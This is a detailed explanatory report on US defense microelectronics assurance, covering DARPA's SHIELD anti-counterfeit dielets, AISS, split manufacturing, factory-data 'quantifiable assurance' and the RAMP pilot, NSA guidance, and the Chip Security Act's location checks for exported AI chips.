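A buyer can reject a counterfeit chip without understanding its circuit if there is a reliable way to tell where the chip came from and what has happened to it since. In February 2014 DARPA invited proposals for Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), a program to put a tiny radio tag, called a dielet, inside the package of each genuine chip.

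### Recycled, relabeled and cloned parts

The launch notice, DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), cited a Senate inquiry that had linked more than a million suspect parts to known compromises of the defense supply chain over two years. The true number of counterfeits is unknown. DARPA wanted to stop six kinds of fraud:

- used parts that sellers pass off as new;
- extra units that a factory makes without a license;
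- parts that failed the maker's tests;
- parts with a false date or reliability grade;
- clones, which may include hidden functions;
- parts that someone has secretly repackaged for another use.

*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, by Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, uses "clone" only for a copy made by someone other than the original manufacturer, and "counterfeit" for a part from the real manufacturer whose condition or history the seller misrepresents. Serge Leef, who later managed SHIELD, said in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* that it is "really difficult" to tell recycled parts from new ones.

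Custody records are hard to maintain over such long supply chains. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an F-35 component that changes hands 15 times before installation. Counterfeiters copy cheap parts as well as expensive ones, so DARPA wanted a tag that cost less than a cent.

### What is in a dielet

A dielet is 0.1 mm on a side and has no battery and no electrical connection to the chip it protects. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Leef put the number of transistors at 100,000. DARPA (2015) wanted the dielet to use less than 50 microwatts. An antenna on the dielet draws this power from the radio waves of the device that reads it. The dielet's memory holds a serial number and a secret key, and an encryption engine uses the key to prove the dielet's identity.

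The sensors have to work while the dielet has no power. Draper, a Massachusetts engineering laboratory, built one around a floating gate, an isolated piece of a transistor that stores electric charge. Freifeld and Chaparala write in *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies* that heat or radiation drains some of the charge, and nobody can restore it once the dielet leaves the trusted site that programmed it. They tested the sensor by heating it above 200°C for about 90 seconds at a time, which is typical of soldering. An X-ray dose of 700 rad had about the same effect as one of these heatings, and a typical three-dimensional X-ray scan delivers nearly 30 times that dose. But some metal lids would have blocked the test X-rays completely, so the sensor's response depends on the package.

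Manufacturers also solder genuine chips onto boards, so exposure to heat alone does not prove tampering. The buyer has to know how many times the part should have been heated. A chip sold as new that has already been soldered probably came off an old board.

Draper also made the dielet fragile so that nobody could move it to another chip. It thinned a test wafer to 10 micrometers and etched a pattern 7 micrometers deep into the back, which left 3 micrometers of silicon in places. Prying the dielet loose should break it or strain its circuits enough to disable it. The pattern was hard to get right because the dielet also has to survive insertion and normal use. Some of Draper's trial patterns made the dielet stronger.

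### One authentication

To check a part, an operator holds a reader against the package and connects it to the server through a phone or tablet. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The reader's radio waves power the dielet, which sends its serial number.
2. The reader passes the number to the server, and the server returns a challenge, which is an unencrypted number.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result, along with its sensor readings.
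4. The server uses its own copy of the key to check the answer, then looks for signs of tampering in the sensor readings.

A counterfeiter who copies only the serial number cannot answer the challenge. Replaying an old answer also fails if the server uses a new challenge each time.

Jin and van Dijk's *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD* describes a "try-and-check" attack on DARPA's example version of this exchange. The attack was possible because the same challenge and the same sensor readings always produced the same encrypted answer. An attacker could record a dielet's answer, move the dielet to a fake chip and repeat the challenge. If the two answers matched, the sensors had not registered the move, and the attacker could safely sell the fake.

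Even if only one move in ten escaped the sensors, under DARPA's example the attacker could throw away the nine failures and sell only fakes that pass. Jin and van Dijk proposed adding a counter that never repeats, so that each answer looks different even if the sensor readings have not changed. The attacker could then no longer tell which fakes would pass, and nine in ten would alert the server. Their version also needs one encryption instead of two. DARPA's example had this flaw, but the dielets that its contractors built may not have.

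### The two designs

Northrop Grumman and SRI International led the two main teams. In the table below, the details of Northrop Grumman's dielet come from the company's engineer Chorosinski, RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) and a supplier's announcement on Design & Reuse. The details of SRI's dielet come from Bernstein and colleagues and from Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*.

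| | Northrop Grumman | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Size (micrometers) | 100 × 100 × 20 | 100 × 100 × 30 |
| Node | 14 nm | 28 nm, made by TSMC |
| Memory | 320 bits for the serial number and key | 64-bit serial number and 256-bit key |
| Range | Close contact; no distance given | Close contact; no distance given |
| Power | 10 microwatts for the memory; no total given | Drawn from the reader; no figure given |
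| Sensors | Designed to register heat of at least 220°C | None mentioned |
| Tests | Planned to deliver 1,000 dielets and try to catch planted counterfeits | Placed a dielet in an FPGA's package and showed a successful authentication in 1–2 seconds |

Such small antennas have a short range. A comparable experimental radio chip, 116 micrometers on a side, worked only within about a millimeter. That is enough for checking loose parts on a bench, but a heat sink could keep the reader too far from a chip already in a machine.

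SRI's demonstration is good evidence that a dielet can prove its identity, but much weaker evidence that the system catches tampering, because Kane and colleagues do not describe any sensors on the dielet or any attempt to defeat it. Northrop Grumman's planned trial would have been more informative, since its engineers meant to slip counterfeits into a real supply chain and see whether the system caught them. DARPA's program page describes the three phases and marks SHIELD as complete, but gives no results from such a trial.

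### The one-cent goal

RFID Journal reported that one 300 mm wafer would yield 3.5 million dielets. At a cent each, they would sell for $35,000. That is several times what foundries typically charge for a wafer at these nodes, so the goal was plausible for the silicon alone.

Installing the dielet in a package costs extra. SRI used a package with a small well to hold it, and planned for chipmakers to ship their products to a SHIELD facility, which would install the dielets and send the products on. For a chip that sells for a few cents, this shipping and installation could easily cost more than the dielet. Someone also has to run the server and supply the readers.

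Route Fifty reported in January 2019 that one cent per dielet was still a target. Later that year Leef told AFCEA that a dielet "costs less than one penny", compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. Neither team is known to have mass-produced its design, so Leef's figure was probably a projection.

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $21 million for SHIELD's development in fiscal year 2016, $18 million in 2017 and a request for $6 million in 2018. These total $45 million, excluding the program's first two years.

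### Looking for a user

By 2019 SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6 on a nine-level scale, meaning a prototype had worked in a realistic setting. Northrop Grumman had hoped that production could start that year, but DARPA was still looking for organizations to take over the technology. Leef mentioned a large defense contractor, a new DoD weapons platform and some chip companies as possible users, without naming them. No supplier or DoD program has publicly announced adopting the dielets.

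DARPA has not explained why. One likely reason is that chipmakers would have to change how they package their products, and DoD buys too few chips to make them do it. Tagging would reduce US chipmakers' losses to counterfeiting, which Bernstein and colleagues put at $7.5 billion a year. But the benefit is small until a maker tags nearly everything it sells, because until then a buyer can't treat a missing tag as suspicious. Tags also do little for old weapons whose parts are long out of production. DARPA wanted dielets that people could attach to existing parts, but someone would first have to verify by other means that each part was genuine.

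### The successor program, AISS

DARPA's next program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), moved the protection into the chip itself. DARPA (2020) attributed the slow spread of hardware security to cost, complexity and a lack of expertise and tools, so AISS aimed to automate the work. A designer would specify how much speed, size, power use and security mattered, and software would generate a chip with a suitable security section. Synopsys, a design-software company, and Northrop Grumman each led a team (Defense Mirror, *DARPA Selects Teams to Implement Secure Silicon Program*, 2020).

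AISS kept SHIELD's idea of enrolling each chip in a secure server. *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef* (Leef, 2021) describes a server that would record a chip's identity when the chip first powers up, during wafer testing. The identity could come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing variations into a unique signature. Because the PUF is part of the chip, a counterfeiter can't remove it and attach it to another. But the designer has to include it before manufacture, so it doesn't help with existing parts.

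Other options in the security section included logic locking, which stops a chip from working properly without a secret key, and watermarks that show who designed it. An "odometer" would estimate how much a chip has been used, which could expose recycled parts without a heat sensor. Leef noted that AISS covered only protections on the chip and that some off-chip support was also necessary.

DARPA's *AISS* web page describes the program's aims but gives no results. One participant, CAD for Trust, reports a working proof of concept, a complete system-on-chip with a PUF, logic locking and watermarking. These features mainly hinder copying and counterfeiting, although AISS also aimed to counter malicious hardware. The program has influenced later research, such as *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), which took its list of threats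 from AISS, including reverse engineering, overproduction and illegal recycling.

### What a valid answer proves

A valid response from a SHIELD dielet shows that something holding an enrolled key is next to the reader and that its sensors report no tampering. To conclude that the chip is genuine, the buyer must also assume that the dielet is still in its original package and that nobody else has the key.

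Both assumptions can fail. SRI loaded the keys during wafer testing and kept copies on a server, so a thief at either place could steal keys and make dielets that pass. Jin and van Dijk proposed instead that each dielet generate its own key, with an activation procedure to protect dielets in transit between a trusted factory and a trusted assembly plant. The assumption that the dielet stays in place depends on its fragility. *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tag that uses the way radio waves scatter where it meets the item as a fingerprint. Moving the tag should change the fingerprint.

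Even if both assumptions hold, the dielet's answer provides no information about the host chip's circuits, because the dielet is not connected to them. In its launch notice, DARPA promised "100 percent assurance" against clones, including those with hidden functions. The dielet could expose an outsider's clone, which would have no enrolled dielet. But if someone put a trojan in the authentic design, or the foundry added one, the maker would tag the altered chips like any others and they would all pass.

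Newer methods have the same limit. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a way to authenticate chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine in one package. The method rejects a chiplet that lacks the right secret, but an authentic chiplet with a trojan inside would have that secret and pass.

Bernstein and colleagues also wanted to attach dielets to masks and wafers and keep a tamper-resistant log of test outputs, which they suggested could ensure trusted components from an untrusted factory. This would make it harder to swap a mask or wafer, but a dielet on a mask's frame does not show that the mask's pattern matches the layout file. The log would also help only with problems that the tests could detect.

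### Carrying one inspection to many chips

Tags could still make costly inspections more useful. Suppose an inspector receives 10,000 finished chips, each with a dielet. The inspector reads all the serial numbers, picks 300 chips at random and takes them apart to compare them with the layout file. If the inspection method catches every trojan and finds none, the share of altered chips is again likely to be at most about 1 percent, or roughly 100 of the remaining 9,700. The server adds the result to the record of each remaining chip. Years later, a buyer can scan one of them and learn that it came from the inspected batch, without trusting everyone who handled it in between.

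This only works if enrollment meets several conditions:

- The inspector, not the supplier, chooses the sample, and only after recording the whole batch. Otherwise the supplier could submit clean chips for inspection and tag altered ones later.
- The inspector checks that the dielets are firmly in place. A supplier that installs them could leave some loose enough to move.
- Nobody, including the supplier, can make a second dielet with the same key or change the server's records unnoticed.
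- The record states what the inspector examined, by what method and on how many chips, because a scan cannot make the original inspection any more thorough.

If the inspector takes apart only one chip, as DARPA wanted in TRUST, enrollment also requires a nondestructive test showing that the others match it. The server should be able to withdraw its approval of the whole batch if a later inspection finds a problem. Firmware needs a separate check because anyone who can load new firmware can change what the chip does without disturbing the dielet.

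## Using commercial factories: process data and split manufacturing

Inspection and tagging start with a finished chip, but DoD has also tried to gain confidence in chips from factories it had not cleared by controlling or recording how they are made. The main push came from the military GPS program that could not get its chip from an accredited supplier.

### The military GPS chip

An enemy can jam ordinary GPS signals or broadcast false ones that lead a receiver off course. M-code, a stronger, encrypted signal for military users, is meant to prevent both. DoD wanted a small, low-power receiver card for M-code, built around a new custom chip that contractors could also use in their other receivers. According to Coleman's panel, the program and its vendors considered other designs, other technologies and looser requirements, but found no workable alternative to a commercial factory.

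The obstacles were the accredited-supplier rule in Instruction 5200.44 and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict foreigners' access to designs for military equipment. The program manager would not invite bids until there was a way to satisfy both sets of rules.

DoD's acquisition office refused to waive the first rule, so the program consulted DARPA, Sandia National Laboratories and the Joint Federated Assurance Center and wrote an analysis of how it could protect the chip at a commercial factory. The acquisition office then approved the plan as a pilot for other programs. More than 80 percent of the plan's protections later overlapped with DoD's draft guidance for quantifiable assurance.

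For the second rule, the program argued that ITAR should not apply if the design sent to the factory contained no military features and those features could not be revealed until they were loaded after manufacture. DoD officials helped write a clarification of the rules, which came out in 2019, and the State Department ruled that the vendors' chips were not ITAR-controlled as manufactured. The program invited bids in December 2019. Getting access to the technology had taken more than two years, but waiting for an accredited source could have taken longer, since GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process was not accredited until March 2023.

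This solution keeps the military function secret from the factory, but it makes the step of loading that function more important. It also has a short record, since the chip was still in design and verification in August 2023. The case therefore shows that DoD would accept a commercial factory, but not that the finished chips matched their design.

### Splitting a chip between two factories

IARPA took a different approach in its Trusted Integrated Chips program, which the USC Information Sciences Institute describes as a strategy for making secure chips at advanced foreign factories. The program relied on the fact that only the transistors and lowest wires, which are extremely fine, need the most advanced equipment. The upper layers of wiring are coarser, so an older factory can make them.

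In split manufacturing, an untrusted factory makes the transistors and usually the lowest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory, which adds the rest of the wiring. The first factory can see the gates but not all the connections between them, so it cannot easily tell which gates belong to an encryption engine, for example, and does not know where to attach a trojan.

The protection depends on how many wirings are plausible. If ten loose outputs each connect to a different one of ten loose inputs, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, ways to join them. But design software usually places connected gates close together to keep wires short. If an attacker can use the gates' positions to narrow each output to two likely inputs, at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities remain.

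Teams in the IARPA program built working test chips this way, which showed that one factory can finish another's wafers. Secrecy was the weakness, because attacks based on the distance between gates recovered most of the hidden connections in small test circuits that ordinary software had laid out. Designers can respond by moving gates apart or routing more wires through the upper layers, but this makes the chip larger or slower. They can also hand the wafer over at a lower layer, but then the trusted factory has to make finer wires, which requires the kind of advanced factory DoD was trying to avoid needing.

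Even perfect secrecy would not stop every attack. A saboteur can make chips wear out early by weakening all the transistors, without knowing how they connect. Split manufacturing also produces no evidence about the finished chip, because it is designed to prevent tampering rather than detect it. Coleman's panel did not include split manufacturing among the options it recommended to DoD in 2023.

### What factory records can reveal

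Under quantifiable assurance, a commercial factory makes the whole chip. Chip factories already measure their wafers at many steps, because a small drift in the process can ruin many chips. DoD asks for some of these measurements, along with records from the design team, and has independent reviewers check them for signs of tampering. Coleman's panel said this approach is based on trusting data, whereas Trusted Foundry is based on trusting humans.

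The records and threats in the table below are examples from the panel's slides. The last column illustrates what a reviewer might find.

| Record | Threat | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Verification files for modules bought from other companies | A hidden function in a module | A module in the layout that has no verification file |
| Placement and routing data | A trojan inserted while software lays out the chip | Elements that do not appear in the netlist |
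| Time stamps for each production step | Tampering with a batch, or swapping it | A long delay that the factory can't explain |
| Process measurements | Sabotage of one customer's wafers | A batch that differs from other customers' batches |
| Counts of wafers started, scrapped and shipped | Unauthorized extra chips | A missing wafer |
| Wafer test results | A compromise during manufacture | An unusual pattern of failures |

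Many measurements together can be strong evidence even when each one is weak, as is often the case. Suppose one feature of a factory's transistors is normally 20 nm wide, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nm from wafer to wafer. A wafer that measures 20.6 nm is two standard deviations off, which happens by chance about once in 20 wafers. But if a batch of 25 wafers averages 20.6 nm, the standard error is 0.3/√25, or 0.06 nm, so the batch is ten standard errors off. Chance is very unlikely to explain that, although a newly serviced machine might. To know what is normal, the reviewer also needs data from wafers the factory made for other customers.

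Such measurements work best for finding sabotage that makes chips fail early. A trojan of a few hundred gates would not change the average feature width on a chip with billions of transistors. Reviewers looking for added circuits depend more on design records and evidence that the factory used the right masks.

The congressional committee that ordered Coleman's review was confident in the method partly because commercial companies already use such data to make millions of chips a day with few defects. That is good evidence that the checks are affordable and catch accidental defects, but weaker evidence that they would catch an adversary's changes, because the adversary may know what the factory measures and choose a change that stays within the normal range.

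Quantifiable assurance also depends on honest records. An employee who tampers with one machine will probably leave traces in data they do not control. If the company itself is the adversary, it can hand over clean records for an altered chip. Comparing records from different sources makes this harder, but only a physical check can show that the records belong to the chip the buyer received. The panel's highest level of integrity protection therefore adds an independent review of the design before manufacture and a physical examination of the chip afterward by the Joint Federated Assurance Center's laboratories.

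The panel also wanted designers to make chips easier to check. For example, they could include "canary" structures, whose behavior separately indicates whether the factory followed the right process, and sensors that keep measuring the chip while it is in use. Testers could also run more tests for things the chip should not do, and use light emission or heat to look for activity in circuits that should be idle.

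### What the levels of assurance mean

DoD demands different evidence for different chips. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. A program chooses the level based on how much the nation would be harmed if the whole system failed or an adversary subverted it, and how much the system depends on the chip. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (2022) relays an example from the report in which an airplane's speed sensor is at level 1, its flight controls at level 2 and its encrypted communications at level 3.

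According to Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip designers, level 1 applies when a failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability but essential capabilities would remain. The level also determines which attackers a program has to plan for. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the level 1 guide for FPGAs, covers attacks that need a single point of access, publicly available technology and minimal investment. The adversary DARPA had in mind for TRUST was a nation with its own chip industry, which could do far more.

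For custom chips, the NSA rates each threat by five factors. As Jamison (2026), in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*, explains, they are:

- the access an attacker needs;
- the complexity of the technology;
- the resources required;
- how effective the attack would be;
- how reliably the attacker could aim it at a particular target, effect and time.

The last factor helps distinguish crude sabotage from a kill switch. An attacker who shortens the life of every chip in a batch does not know which weapon will fail or when.

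### The RAMP pilot

Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) was the only DoD program developing quantifiable assurance when Coleman's panel met. Microsoft led the program, which was meant to test whether defense contractors could design chips in the company's commercial cloud and to try out version 3.0 of DoD's draft standard for custom chips.

The pilot used three real DoD designs. BAE Systems contributed a microprocessor for space and a mixed-signal chip, which combines analog and digital circuits. Raytheon contributed a digital transceiver chiplet. Two designs went to Intel for its Intel 16 process and one went to GlobalFoundries for its 12LP process.

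| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Design started |
| December 2022 | Designers sent the final layouts to the factories (tapeout) |
| May 2023 | Factories finished the wafers |
| August 2023 | Planned end of this phase of RAMP |

The pilot tested only level 1, and it followed the chips from design through the shipment of wafers. It did not cover packaging.

Most of the evidence already existed. Both design teams and both factories delivered the data DoD asked for, and the reviewers confirmed that the companies already recorded every type of data in the draft standard except country of origin. The panel expected later designs to take less effort, because much of the extra work came from doing it for the first time. The first review took the longest, and the companies then set up procedures that sped up later ones.

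The main exception was the security review of bought modules, which was not routine and may require extra work from design teams.

The companies compiled the data by hand, in varying formats and levels of detail, so reviewers had trouble comparing deliveries. Reviewers also struggled with the amount of data. They usually examined one type of record at a time, although the panel thought that comparing different types could reveal much more. For example, a reviewer could find an unverified module by checking the list of verified modules against the chip's floorplan. Such comparisons are very slow by hand, so RAMP began working on automating them.

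Restrictions on sharing data were a bigger obstacle. Companies licensed some modules on terms that allowed only named individuals to see the files. Some makers of design software also required confidentiality agreements before anyone could look at their tools' output, which reviewers need to check a design. The GPS program had run into the same obstacle. RAMP managed with case-by-case permissions for three designs, but the panel doubted that this approach would work for many more.

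Battelle and MITRE played the adversary or assessed the method. Battelle is a research organization that was part of RAMP, and MITRE is a nonprofit that conducts research for the government and worked independently of RAMP. The panel reported that the pilot uncovered inconsistencies, undetected vulnerabilities and gaps in the design data. The panel gave no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so the pilot's results cannot be compared with the goals DARPA set for TRUST.

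The manufacturing results were also incomplete when the panel reported. Reviewers had made a preliminary assessment of the design data but were still working on the factory data. The pilot therefore showed that factories can supply the records, but not how well reviewers can use them to find tampering. The Joint Federated Assurance Center still had to analyze the remaining risks and confirm that the method was suitable even for level 1.

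The pilot's small staff may explain some of these gaps. DoD had the equivalent of about four full-time people on RAMP and a related packaging program, compared with 215 on microelectronics assurance as a whole. The panel could not work out how much DoD was spending on quantifiable assurance.

### Where the risk is highest

Coleman's panel ranked the stages of production by, in effect, multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the harm it would do. The table below gives its ratings for custom chips.

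| Stage | Likelihood of an attack on integrity | Integrity risk | Confidentiality risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
| Mask making | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Low | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | High | Medium-high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | High | Medium-high |
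| Configuration and loading of software | High | High | Depends on the program |

The panel rated the harm from a loss of integrity as high at every stage, so the ranking depends only on the likelihoods. The ratings are expert judgments that account for existing protections, rather than counts of past attacks.

The panel rated masks and wafers as low-risk mainly because leading factories are automated, measure constantly and guard designs closely. Packaging, testing and configuration give people more chances to swap parts, misreport results or load the wrong file. DoD also has more influence outside the factory, because its contractors do much of the design and configuration, whereas it can add few requirements to a commercial wafer line. The panel concluded that DoD should put additional spending into those other stages.

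NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) agrees with this ranking on design but differs on the factory. It describes hardware trojans as a risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Collusion, the report's subject, also complicates any ranking that rates each stage separately, because a designer could, for example, leave a gap in the layout for an accomplice at the factory to fill.

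The panel's ranking covers only digital custom chips at advanced nodes, so it may not hold for the older factories that make many of DoD's parts. The panel also seems to assume that the factory's management wants to catch tampering. Automation makes it hard for one dishonest employee to change a chip unnoticed, but it would also carry out a change the company ordered.

### Can assurance be quantified?

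The panel supported the method but rejected its name. It found that "assurance cannot be measured or quantified" and said experts can evaluate it only by using evidence and analysis.

In DARPA's TRUST program, testers could measure a detection rate because they inserted the trojans themselves. To turn that rate into the probability that a given chip is clean, they would also need to know how often adversaries tamper with such chips. Suppose a method finds 90 percent of trojans, raises no false alarms and passes a chip. If 1 in 100 designs has a trojan, the chance that this chip has one is about 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 does, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Nobody has data to choose between these starting rates, and RAMP had not yet estimated the likelihood or impact of individual threats and treated them all as equally risky.

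Factory data can still support weaker but useful claims, such as that nobody delayed a batch and that its measurements matched those of other batches. The panel wanted DoD to set out such claims in an "assurance case", a document that states a claim about a chip, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. It also advised treating the data as input to a program office's decision about remaining risk, rather than as a test that a chip passes or fails.

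The panel's other main objection was that quantifiable assurance works only if factories in the United States and abroad are willing to share data. DoD buys too few chips to insist, and process data are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets. The panel proposed that DoD standardize its requests so that companies could offer the extra checks as a commercial product. It also suggested using subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act as an incentive. Both ideas could help with US factories, but subsidies give DoD no leverage over a foreign company that has not received one.

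DoD's work also left out off-the-shelf parts, covering only custom chips and FPGAs. Older factories with little automation produce too little data for the method to help much. DoD had not clearly defined success or established how long a review would take or what it would cost. A warning that arrives after the wafers are finished could delay a program for months, because the only remedy may be to remake the chip.

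The panel nevertheless thought it would be wrong to use the method's immaturity as an excuse for inaction. It called the choice between process data and accreditation a "false dichotomy", since each covers a weakness in the other. Factory data can check the integrity that accreditation takes for granted. But a data check cannot satisfy a law that limits who may see a classified or export-controlled design. The panel proposed that programs choose among four options:

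- an ordinary chip from a reputable commercial supplier;
- a commercial chip with data checks;
- data checks plus export-control restrictions on who sees the design;
- data checks plus protections for classified information, such as Trusted Foundry.

This answer is convincing on confidentiality, because the two methods serve different purposes, but less complete on integrity. Both methods need the company's cooperation, and neither compares the finished circuit with its layout. Factory managers who wanted to deceive DoD could defeat the data checks, though cleared staff and outside assessors on site would make the deception harder to organize.

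### What DoD and Congress have done since

When the panel reported, Heidi Shyu, then DoD's head of research and engineering, told Aviation Today that the panel's work would inform "evolving standards", including the department's 5200 series of manuals. According to Blessing, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required DoD to set these security standards for its chip purchases by January 1, 2021. The panel found them still unfinished more than two and a half years after that deadline.

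The first major change came in February 2024, when the Department of Defense reissued Instruction 5200.44. *DoDI 5200.44* (2024) requires critical components to have a level of assurance that matches the system's criticality and the component's role in it. It also kept the accreditation rule. Blessing writes that Congress again stressed hardware assurance in the defense act for fiscal year 2025.

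In June 2025 the Department of Defense made evidence a formal part of its policy in Instruction 5200.50, which implemented a requirement in a December 2016 defense act. The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as "justified confidence" that comes from a logical, risk-informed evaluation of evidence supported by data. It does not use the term "quantifiable assurance".

The instruction allows programs to use such evidence as one way to obtain chips, so a GPS program starting today would have a recognized alternative to asking for a waiver, although it would still have to take the accreditation rule into account. The instruction leaves DMEA to establish the procedures and criteria, and does not list the factory records a program should collect or specify how much evidence is enough. It divides the work among existing offices instead of creating the two bodies that the panel had recommended,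 a standards board led by the NSA and a central office to connect programs with suitable suppliers.

On August 25, 2026, the NSA and the Joint Federated Assurance Center published more detailed guidance for custom chips, consisting of a catalog of threats and a guide to level 1 protections. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalog has 18 categories, including compromised design requirements, computer systems, design software and bought modules. The guide gives several ways to reduce each risk, so programs can choose what suits them.

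Rambus reports that under the guide, programs must still use DMEA-accredited processes and suppliers unless they request a waiver. The guide also recommends extra validation unless accredited suppliers carry out the chip's entire development and production. This goes beyond the older model, in which a program could use an accredited foundry and give little attention to the unaccredited companies that handled the chip before and after it.

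NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* is still incomplete for custom chips. The agency defined its three levels in July 2022 and had published FPGA guides for levels 2 and 3 by June 2023, but it did not publish the level 1 guide for custom chips until August 2026. The custom-chip guides for levels 2 and 3 are still to come, so the least public guidance exists for the most demanding cases, in which a capable nation targets a vital system.

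Less public information is available about follow-on pilots. DoD had already made an agreement with Intel in 2021 for a related program, RAMP-C, which arranged commercial foundry services for DoD. Both RAMP and RAMP-C belonged to DoD's Trusted and Assured Microelectronics effort, and HigherGov reports that the budget line of that name ends in 2025. DoD has not published a final account of how well reviewers could detect tampering from RAMP's manufacturing data.

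Civilian agencies and companies are also still discussing basic terms and standards. In January 2026 NIST held a hardware security workshop with people from industry, universities and government. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists common terminology, unified standards and tiers of assurance among the participants' priorities, along with guidance for chiplets and AI hardware.

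The new NSA guide does not fill that last gap. Rambus reports that it mainly covers single-chip packages and excludes firmware and software. Many AI processors combine several chips and stacks of memory in one package, and their firmware controls much of what they do. A reviewer could apply parts of the guide to each chip, but would need other methods to check how the chips are connected and what code they run.

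## What the record implies for a national rule on AI chips

A government that requires AI chips to carry a governance feature can block sales of chips that don't comply, as long as the designer is under its jurisdiction. DoD never had this power. In the United States, the proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether they have been diverted to a prohibited country.

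### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senators introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on May 8, 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (The Lobby News, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By July, the act was expected to be in the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

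On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding the chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the details below could change.

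They come from a version dated June 28, 2026, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in the House. It gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center AI chips. The mechanism can be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a reliable company, usually a US one, that it still controls all its chips;
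- location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server;
- another method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the third option needs a function on the chip. The text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, or features such as a kill switch. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to a company that makes chips but does not design them, such as TSMC. No provision calls for anyone to compare a finished chip with its design.

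Stronger requirements could come later. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale. It could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this schedule could delay better mechanisms until four years after the law passes, and notes that the original bill set the first deadline at 180 days.

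The June text is also weaker than the March committee version in other ways. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and required companies to report failed checks and tampering. The June text ties verification to whatever Commerce recommends and provides only that the final rule "may" include the reporting duty.

The federal cost estimate for the Chip Security Act mostly covers paperwork rather than inspection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require ten more federal employees and $12 million through 2031. It also puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but that figure includes only what companies that do not need an export license would spend on providing information. The office does not count new license conditions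 as mandates, so its estimate leaves out most of the cost of the security mechanisms.

### How a regulator would know the feature is there

A location check partly verifies itself. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometers away by fiber. Extra delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

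Accuracy depends on how much of the delay comes from equipment rather than distance. A third of a millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 20 miles to the radius within which the chip could be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimated best achievable accuracy of 20 miles, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighboring data centers. The method also can't show who is using a chip remotely.

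A correct response from a chip is evidence that it has the required function. A regulator can therefore check millions of chips for it without opening any of them, whereas DARPA's inspection programs had to destroy the chips they examined most closely.

As with SHIELD's dielets, the answer shows only that something holding the right key is near the server. A smuggler who extracts the key could leave a small device there to answer while the chip runs in another country. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the key can get out, which depends on the chip's circuits, its firmware and how the maker installed the key.

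*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several ways to locate chips. It favors timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also warns of serious shortcomings in the method that have received too little attention. Its proposed inspections would look for missing or moved chips, not for unauthorized circuits.

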